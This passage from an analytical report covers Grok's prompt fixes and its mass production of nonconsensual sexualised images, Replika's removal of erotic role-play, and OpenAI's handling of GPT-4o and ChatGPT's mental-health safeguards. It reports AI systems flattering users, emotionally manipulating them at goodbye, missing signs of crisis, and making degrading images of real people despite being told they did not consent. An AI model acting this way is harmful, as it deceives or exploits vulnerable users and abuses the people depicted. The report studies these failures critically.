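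xAI made a second fix a few days later. It had found that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When asked what it thought about a topic, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said. The Decoder pointed out that nothing in Grok 4's official prompt told it to consult Musk. xAI nonetheless dealt with this by editing the prompt, and Willison identified the key addition as a requirement that answers come from Grok's "independent analysis". xAI thus used a prompt edit to remedy behaviour that the prompt had apparently not caused. The fact that deleting some lines stopped the July posts is therefore only weak evidence that those lines were the whole cause.

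The surname problem also shows that xAI could not undo all the effects of its instructions by removing them. Many web pages now described what Grok had posted, and the next model was reading them.

### Checking a prompt from outside

xAI had published its old prompts, so outsiders could rerun them. According to The Decoder, The New York Times used Grok's developer service to ask it 41 political questions under prompts from different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok avoided the question under the May 16 prompt but took a position under the July 6 one. Between those dates, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" about right-wing violence and promised to fix it. The Times concluded that xAI had pushed Grok's answers to the right.

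The reporters' test is a decent experiment because they varied the prompt and could see what difference it made. Nobody can run a similar test on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI changed the weights and neither version is still available.

According to xAI, though, code outside the published prompt added the harmful lines, so a reader checking GitHub on July 8 would apparently have found the "politically incorrect" line but not the ones xAI later blamed. A published prompt is a good check on a reversal only if it includes all the text the model receives.

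### Two restrictions in January 2026

xAI opened image generation and editing to all Grok users in December 2025. Interest exploded on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, against 311,762 in the nine days before, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. That is about 200,000 for each day that the company waited.

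The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that the total was above three million, this time including men and children. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 found in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000. The group also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, so some images in its totals may be legal.

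On January 8, X imposed its first restriction, limiting image creation through the Grok account to paying users. Conger and colleagues found that this significantly reduced the number of images. The restriction was still badly aimed, because it blocked harmless edits by non-paying users while allowing subscribers to make abusive ones. The deepfake expert Henry Ajder told Fortune (2026) that a month's subscription was "not a robust solution". Payment may make abusers easier to trace, which could deter some of them.

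The European Commission ordered X on January 8, 2026 to preserve its documents about Grok, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

On January 14 X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images to show real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reported that the restriction applied to paying users too, and that X would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. X called these "technological measures" and did not explain how they worked.

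The company now says it "acted promptly". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, disputes this and notes that Musk first responded by laughing at the images. The delay is harder to defend because xAI disabled all of the account's replies within a day in the July episode. It could presumably have suspended image editing alone while it built something better. One difference is that image editing was popular. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

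### How well the block worked

Conger and colleagues found that after the January 14 block, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

In the most careful test, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* has the results.

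| Test dates | Requests | Grok complied |
|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The reporters had warned Grok in 31 of the first 45 cases that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so a working safeguard was possible.

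Reuters could not tell whether the drop between the two batches reflected a change at xAI. It may well not have, since a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if Grok's compliance rate had stayed the same. xAI answered questions about the tests with "Legacy Media Lies" and did not say whether it had changed anything. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results show that Grok complied despite a lack of consent, but not that it would produce the most serious illegal material.

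Other tests found more gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes how Grok edited a reporter's photographs of himself to show him in bikinis and fetish gear. Grok did this for free in the app, on the website and in the chatbot interface on X, and the website did not require an account.

Some other evidence is less direct. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content it examined. But sexual images of invented adults are a separate matter from images of real people. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such deepfakes were still on Grok's platform. That is a failure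 to remove images, but old ones can stay online after a company has stopped people from making more.

### Where the cases stand

Ofcom's investigation is still open but now covers only X, although much of the remaining trouble was on Grok's own app and website. Ofcom determined on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside Britain's Online Safety Act. The country's data protection regulator has opened a separate investigation.

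Ofcom ran its own tests of X and Grok in February and March. It says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, that it will concentrate on X's duties over illegal content. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed this fault when Ofcom told it. Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding against X over the images. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

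The European Commission said it would carefully assess the January block, and on January 26 it announced a formal investigation of X. The case still had no outcome on December 3, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, called on the Commission to enforce the existing law, which requires X to assess the risks of its services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had mentioned Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in the week of December 3.

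French police searched X's Paris office on February 3 as part of a criminal investigation that also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for this in late August, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

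Thirty-five US state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and on January 16 California ordered it to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under consumer protection law. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia argues X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because people could still make the images on Grok's app and website. X's announcement referred specifically to "the Grok account", so it may have been literally accurate, but the court will have to decide whether it was still misleading.

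The company replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and reports offenders to the police. It has also brought at least three lawsuits against users. But Harrison Dupré cites the US clearing house for reports of child abuse material, which said that more than 90% of xAI's referrals lacked the information needed to act on them.

Virginia's evidence includes xAI's published system prompts. In them, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. The state could quote these lines because xAI had made them public. A competitor that keeps its prompts secret does not risk having them quoted against it until a court orders it to hand them over.

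## GPT-4o removed, restored and retired: when users depend on the old behaviour

Users of the companion app Replika had a stronger complaint than Grok users who wanted to undress strangers. In early 2023, Replika's developer, Luka, removed something that many users had paid for and some had built a relationship around. Two and a half years later, OpenAI ran into the same problem on a much larger scale with GPT-4o.

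### Replika in early 2023

Replika's users talk to a chatbot that acts as a friend, a mentor or a partner, and about half of them are in a romantic relationship with it. Subscribers could also engage in erotic role-play with it. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. It tightened its age checks, but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide without telling them.

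AI companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject". Users didn't know why the companions had changed or how long the change would last. On Reddit, some said they felt heartbroken and suddenly rejected, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

On March 24, Luka restored the feature for anyone who had signed up before February 1. Its chief executive said that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". A sign-up date is a fairly good way to separate users who are already attached from those who aren't, but it didn't address the regulator's complaint about minors. A minor who had joined in January would also meet the cutoff, so protecting children depended on the new age checks.

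### How much distress, and did the reversal help?

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and his colleagues first surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit, who rated their relationship with their companion as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, but less so than the one with a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various permanent losses: 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The participants were enthusiasts recruited from fan communities, so the typical user is probably less attached.

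The researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, 3,072 from before the removal and 9,721 from after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts mentioning mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of posts), and mentions of a refund rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal very likely caused the increase.

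The size of the harm is harder to judge because the figures count posts, and upset people post more. The software that labelled the posts also made mistakes. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

The posts end in February, almost a month before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether the restoration helped. The team tested that separately, in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Each imagined an update that either turned their companion cold or left it the same. Half also read that they could return to the original.

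Participants who imagined their companion turning cold rated their mourning at 50.6 out of 100 on average without the option to go back and 39.0 with it. Those who imagined no change and had no such option averaged 8.5, so the option removed a little over a quarter of the extra mourning. But people who imagined no change mourned more with the option (16.2), perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. The results suggest that a reversal repairs some of the damage, but they are a poor guide to the effects of weeks of real disruption because participants rated an imagined loss on the spot.

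In a further experiment with 302 users, even an update that simply improved a companion's understanding of language caused slightly more mourning than no update (21.4 against 13.9).

### GPT-4o disappears for three days

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) treats the launch of GPT-5 as a second natural experiment of this kind and cites later work by De Freitas's group on both events. The obvious difference is that OpenAI never sold ChatGPT as a companion.

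GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and, by Wu's count, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from the app for most users. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes some users who had lost a working routine and others who felt they had lost someone. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes said that GPT-4o had helped its author through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, three days after the launch, Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return, and it came back as a legacy option for paying users. Altman also promised to show people which model was answering them, and he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their work.

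Altman regretted only the suddenness and the broken workflows, and he left open whether GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it most. The evidence available that weekend gave some cause for worry. The Wall Street Journal had just published an analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations, including dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The conversations went back to May 2023, so GPT-4o cannot account for all of them. But OpenAI had also found in its launch tests that GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as the model replacing it, and the company restored it anyway.

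### A switch in the middle of the conversation

OpenAI soon added a safeguard that made the restoration less complete. On September 2, 2025, it announced it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On September 27, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation turned to sensitive and emotional topics.

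In principle this is a sensible compromise, because people who like GPT-4o for writing stories can keep using it, and a user in crisis gets a model that is better at recognising the crisis.

Paying users could now select GPT-4o and get a different model. The people who had fought hardest for GPT-4o often wanted it for emotional conversations, so the switch removed it just when they valued it. Every false positive interrupted a user who needed no help, and some complained that the switch broke off established conversations.

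OpenAI's stated concern about these conversations was "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and in late August 2025 it listed a reduction in such reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In November, a member of its technical staff who posts as roon wrote, in a post since deleted, that "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon".

### Retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work over and preferred its warmth. It said their feedback had since shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a friendlier style or adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, according to the company.

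That 0.1% could easily have been hundreds of thousands of people. Platformer had put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users the previous August, and 0.1% of that is 700,000, though fewer people use it on any one day. OpenAI also did not say whether it counted free users in the total. If it did, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher.

According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o inside their Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, seven weeks after everyone else lost it. Old conversations with GPT-4o stayed in users' accounts, but newer models replied when users continued them.

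In its January notice, OpenAI announced no change for developers. The dated versions of GPT-4o did stay available to them, but on February 17 OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest, which had given developers the version used in the app. OpenAI had never released a dated copy of that version, so once business customers' access ended on April 3, nobody outside the company could use or test the model that people had campaigned for.

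Removing GPT-4o worked partly as a safety measure, because it ended access to a more sycophantic model that OpenAI had associated with unhealthy reliance. But in its January notice, OpenAI explained the decision by citing low usage and a wish to focus on current models, and it even promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". Safety may have been a major private reason, or the company may just not have wanted to maintain an old model. Users who disagreed with the decision could dispute only the commercial reasons OpenAI had given.

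### What the protesters wanted

Protesters used the hashtag #keep4o, and several researchers have studied their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read all of them. About 13% described practical reliance, such as a creative business built around the model's habits, and about 27% described attachment to the model. Around 6% described both, and well over half fitted none of the study's categories.

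These percentages are shares of posts from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people can change them considerably. People on X also write for an audience, which may encourage dramatic expressions of grief. The study shows that both kinds of dependence were common among the people who protested, but it cannot show how common either was among ChatGPT's users as a whole.

Lai also examined why some users went from private disappointment to demanding rights. Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights 27.7% of the time, against 14.9% for other posts. The figure was 51.6% for posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 of them. The language of grief and friendship showed no clear difference between posts that mentioned losing a choice and those that didn't. It is plausible that some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change,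 and that OpenAI could have avoided this anger while still replacing the model. The study is observational, though, and people who talk about coercion may just be more inclined to talk about rights.

Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, coded 150 posts from the first two days, mostly from X, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but it may equally reflect who was posting in each language that weekend. Even the English figure is well above Lai's 27%, which shows how much these numbers depend on the search terms and on what a coder counts as attachment.

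Wu's study is far larger and also covers the retirement. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could have up to two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
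|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared working history | 11% |

The most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, which it could have done without bringing anything back. This demand appeared in 46% of the 27,560 posts that made one, slightly more than the 42% that asked for continued access to GPT-4o. Objections to changes in the model's behaviour, including the switching of conversations, appeared in 21%, and requests for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

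This evidence has limits. Every post carried a hashtag asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, but Wu did not count the hashtag on its own as a demand, so the 42% is too low as a measure of how many people wanted the model back. Checks on the automated coding are also incomplete. One researcher has recoded the reasons in 200 posts, with moderate to good agreement, but nobody has yet checked the demands this way. The accounts averaged about ten posts each, and users who were happy to move on had little reason to use the hashtag.

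### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said that GPT-4o's successors were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tried to measure this in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations of ten turns each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and falling in love with the AI. The researchers ran each conversation five times per model, using GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, a small version of GPT-5. An automated system scored the resulting 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

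| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly between the models. Crisis detection improved, but advice safety (avoiding harmful advice and leaving professional matters to professionals) got worse. In the panic-attack conversation, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for advice safety and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

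The most worrying result, which the averages don't show, came from a conversation in which a 17-year-old gradually reveals a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the second and third turns, and it missed the crisis in two of the five runs. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was also much less consistent at detecting crises overall. Five runs are very few, but if the pattern is real, it supports sending such conversations to a newer model. A user who loved GPT-4o could easily have had many good conversations with it without seeing this failure.

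Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o felt warmer because its answers varied more and people remember the best moments. This is possible, but its empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's. The scores for o4-mini varied more than either, yet it didn't attract the same attachment, which they explain by saying that few ordinary users talked to it.

There are better reasons to doubt that the study settles the argument about warmth. The empathy scores were so close to the top of the scale that there was little room for a difference to show. The first author founded the company that owns the scoring system, and no human experts checked its scores for the study. The user's lines were scripted, so nobody could react to what the model said. The study tested GPT-5-mini through the developer service, while many protesters were comparing GPT-4o with the full GPT-5 in the app. It also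 lists its older model only as GPT-4o, so it may have tested a dated version and not the one people were mourning.

The scoring system defines empathy as recognising and validating what someone feels. A model can do that well in a style that a particular person finds flat. Nearly a third of the reasoned posts in Wu's study were about style and quality, and the Keemans' null result doesn't show that those users imagined the difference.

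### Is dependence a reason to keep the model?

Suddenly removing something people depend on seems to hurt them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons. For 19 of the 30, the researchers collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, and used software to detect signs of distress.

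On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, though the second estimate is less certain and its range includes no change. The odds of suicidal expression were about 46% higher after a company removed something that sustained the relationship than after changes that left the relationship intact. The researchers put the removal of GPT-4o in the first group and the sycophantic update of April 2025 in the second.

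For most kinds of change, the study included a case only if users had publicly complained, so its averages overstate the effect of an ordinary update. The data also come from forums rather than from patients. Even so, a company that removes a companion overnight should expect some users to suffer, which is a good reason to take care in how it removes one.

Users' grief is a weak argument for keeping the model. It shows how much the loss hurts them, but it is little evidence that the model was good for them, since people also grieve when they leave bad relationships. Finding out whether GPT-4o helped its most attached users would require comparing how they fared with and without it over months, and the study by Do and colleagues ends after two weeks.

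The opposite argument is that the dependence is itself the damage, and some of it may well be. *I exist solely for you, remember?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a working paper in which De Freitas and his co-authors found that many companion apps answered a user's goodbye with emotional manipulation. Some users then stayed engaged after saying goodbye for up to 14 times as long as they otherwise might have. A company that creates attachment this way can hardly cite it as a reason to keep the product unchanged. The study was about companion apps and is not evidence that ChatGPT did the same, though GPT-4o's flattery might have had a similar effect without anyone intending it.

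Still, people can depend on a model without being harmed by it. A designer who has spent a year learning how GPT-4o responds to instructions depends on it much as they would on any other good tool. Some lonely people may also be better off with a chatbot than with nobody. De Freitas and colleagues cite several studies in which companion apps reduced loneliness, including one with causal evidence. If OpenAI treated every strong preference for an old model as a sign of unhealthy dependence, it could dismiss any complaint about a bad update.

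The most vocal users are a poor source of evidence on how a model affects the people who use it, which is what matters. Someone may be delighted with a chatbot that is feeding their delusion, as the people who wrote to Altman in March 2025 were. OpenAI could have learned more by retiring GPT-4o for different users on randomly assigned dates over a couple of months, with safeguards for anyone in crisis, and comparing those who had lost it with those who still had it. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else appears to have published such a study.

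Naito also argues that the longer a company leaves an attachment-forming model in place, the more people become attached and the harder it gets to make a safety change later. The 150 posts in Naito's study do not test this, but OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 fits it. The model's retirement six months later fits it less well. Attachment made that change harder, but OpenAI went ahead even though posting under #keep4o peaked around February 13.

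Current evidence suggests that users' dependence on an old model is a good reason to slow down a change, but not to cancel it. How much to slow it down depends on how much harm the old model does in the meantime.

### Notice, overlap and personality settings

An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose that removing a model overnight causes 100 units of distress, and that every 30 days of notice cuts this in half. Keeping the model running causes h units of harm a day. With T days of notice, the total is

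h × T + 100 × 2^(−T/30)

| Notice | h = 0.2 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 days | 74 | 86 | 116 |
| 30 days | 56 | 80 | 140 |
| 90 days | 31 | 103 | 283 |

If the model does little harm, three months' notice is clearly better than two weeks. If it does a lot, the company should remove it at once and focus on helping people cope. Platformer reached a similar view without the arithmetic, arguing for at least several months' notice unless there is a risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's 15 days would make sense if it believed GPT-4o was doing considerable harm. But then it is hard to see why business customers could keep it in Custom GPTs for another seven weeks, unless OpenAI thought they used it in less risky ways. If OpenAI believed the harm was small, 15 days was oddly short notice for the people most personally attached to the model.

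The assumption that notice halves the distress is generous. Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from advance communication, although signs of depression grew somewhat faster in the days after unannounced changes. Their test was weak because they counted the week's warning before the companion app Soulmate shut down as adequate. They also cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced feelings of loss, especially among attached users. Notice does not eliminate grief. Anthropic gave two months' warning before it shut off its Claude 3 models in the summer of 2025, and about 200 people still held a mock funeral.

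The evidence for practical help is somewhat stronger. Do and colleagues looked at whether the company had offered anything concrete, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old model, a refund or mental-health resources. Without any such help, the odds of lonely posts were about 49% higher at the moment of change (plausible range 7% to 108%). The gap then shrank by nearly 4% a day, which would close it in about ten days. The study groups all these kinds of help together, although a refund and continued access are very different to someone who has lost a companion, so its results don't show which kinds work.

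Keeping the old model available beside the new one is the most direct way to help users who depend on it. GPT-4o's return gave paying users about six months of overlap, and by the end nearly everyone was using something else. That suggests the overlap worked for most people, though many may have switched only because another model was the default. Those still using GPT-4o when it was retired were probably the most attached, and they were also the people for whom a sycophantic model carried the most risk.

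Luka restored Replika's old behaviour only for existing users, which kept the group relying on it from growing. OpenAI could similarly have let only established users keep GPT-4o. A company can also withdraw a behaviour gradually. In late 2025, after a 14-year-old user's suicide and mounting legal pressure, the companion service Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day, then ended open-ended chats for them. Losing the chats still distressed some of them.

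About 1,000 posts in Wu's study asked for something more permanent, such as a preserved version or published weights. Publishing the weights would have satisfied the people who wanted to keep GPT-4o forever, but it would also have made every later safety fix optional, including switching crisis conversations to another model. Offering a dated version to developers and researchers would have been a smaller step, and it would have let them check what had changed.

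OpenAI relied mainly on personality settings. These suit people who liked GPT-4o's tone, and they let the company keep its newer safety training. They do less for people who thought of the model as a particular individual. One user in Lai's study, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Making a newer model warmer does not address that loss. OpenAI has not published evidence on how many former GPT-4o users found the settings an adequate substitute.

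The models underlying the settings also keep changing. On March 11, 2026, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, one of the two models it said GPT-4o's admirers had helped shape.

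## ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions and the plan to relax them

OpenAI offered GPT-4o's admirers friendlier personality settings as part of a broader promise to relax ChatGPT's restrictions. On October 14, 2025, Altman wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He said it had since mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and could relax the restrictions "in most cases". ChatGPT would get more personality and, from around December, write erotica for verified adults, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025).

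OpenAI had withdrawn the April update because it was plainly bad. But by OpenAI's own account, the restrictions it now wanted to loosen were working, and Altman gave their success as a reason to loosen them. That argument is good only if a more precise safeguard now provides the same protection.

### What OpenAI had tightened

In the weeks after launching the less sycophantic GPT-5, OpenAI began switching sensitive conversations to other models, reminded people to take breaks during long sessions and gave parents some control over teenagers' accounts. It also started searching conversations for talk of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI made a further update to the default model on October 3, 11 days before Altman's post, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

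According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped with this work by writing ideal answers to difficult messages and rating the models' replies. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing, for example, what a conversation about delusions looks like and how a model should respond. It used these guides to train and grade the model.

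OpenAI (2025) also changed its written rules. The Model Spec dated October 27 extended a rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. In one example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow. The model should suggest rest and a talk with someone the user trusts instead of looking up fares. A good friend would probably do the same, but a model that applied the rule too broadly would frustrate users who were just excited about a holiday.

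OpenAI estimated that the October update cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers by 65% in difficult conversations about mental health, by 65% in those about self-harm, and by about 80% in those where users seemed too attached to the chatbot. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies counted 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Even these experts often disagreed about what a good answer was, agreeing with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

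The most dramatic result overstates the improvement. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, the new model complied with OpenAI's rules 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. Because OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, the old model was bound to do badly and almost any new version would look better. The estimates from real traffic avoid this problem, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rates with them, so outsiders can't tell how many bad answers remained.

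Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that independent testers also found GPT-5 safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the child-safety group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems but unable to detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it responded significantly better in simulated crises but still faltered when users felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses matter more if the chatbot starts acting like a friend again.

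### What the distress estimates mean

On October 27, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in mental distress, 13 days after Altman said the serious mental-health issues were under control.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users, if 800 million a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
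| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure leaves out.

The figures come from a sample of conversations that OpenAI's safety team analysed after GPT-5's release, using a system that flags possible cases. OpenAI compared detecting these cases to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

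Different true rates can produce the same estimate when the detection system makes errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches 80% of them but also flags 0.03% of everyone else. The estimate will be about 0.07%, the same as if the true share were 0.1% and the system caught 60% of those users and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest. OpenAI did not say how often its system misses these users or wrongly flags others, and it warned that its estimates might change materially.

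Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since people with psychosis use popular products like everyone else. A single estimate also can't show a trend. The number of people who show signs in a given week is much smaller than the number at risk. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

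The estimates also describe people using ChatGPT when it already had many of the new safeguards, so low numbers are weak evidence about what would happen without those safeguards.

### What OpenAI relaxed and what it didn't

| Altman's promise | Timing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A personality more like GPT-4o's, for those who want it | "In a few weeks" | Took effect: by late November 2025 users could choose styles such as "friendly" and "quirky" |
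| Fewer restrictions "in most cases" | Not stated | Unclear, because Altman did not list them |
| Erotica for verified adults | December 2025 | Never launched |

The second promise is hard to check. OpenAI made its written rules on mental health stricter two weeks after Altman made the promise. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) tightened them again that December by adding principles for users aged 13 to 17. Altman may have meant that OpenAI would tighten its rules for people in crisis and relax them for everybody else. But without a list, nobody outside OpenAI could tell which protections it had removed.

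Before Altman's post, OpenAI had also slightly loosened its rules on sexual content. In the first draft of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) told models to refuse a request for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train. By October 2025, the approved answer to the same request was a steamy but non-explicit story. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, traces the more relaxed approach to a February 2025 revision, which OpenAI described as a move away from "AI paternalism". OpenAI still prohibited explicit erotica outside contexts such as art and science.

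### How the erotica plan fell apart

OpenAI planned to allow explicit text but no explicit images, audio or video. The plan depended on keeping children out. OpenAI told Nolan that it was building a system to predict whether a user was over 18. If the prediction was uncertain, the system would treat the user as a minor, and adults could then prove their age.

At one point the age-check system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. With around 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million, though not all of them would have asked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

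A stricter setting would have let fewer minors through but forced more adults to prove their age. OpenAI could also have required proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica, which is what "verified adults" would normally mean. That would have made the 12% figure much less important, but many adults would hate handing over an identity document for this purpose.

OpenAI also could not allow sexual content just by switching off a filter, because it had trained its models to avoid such content. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.

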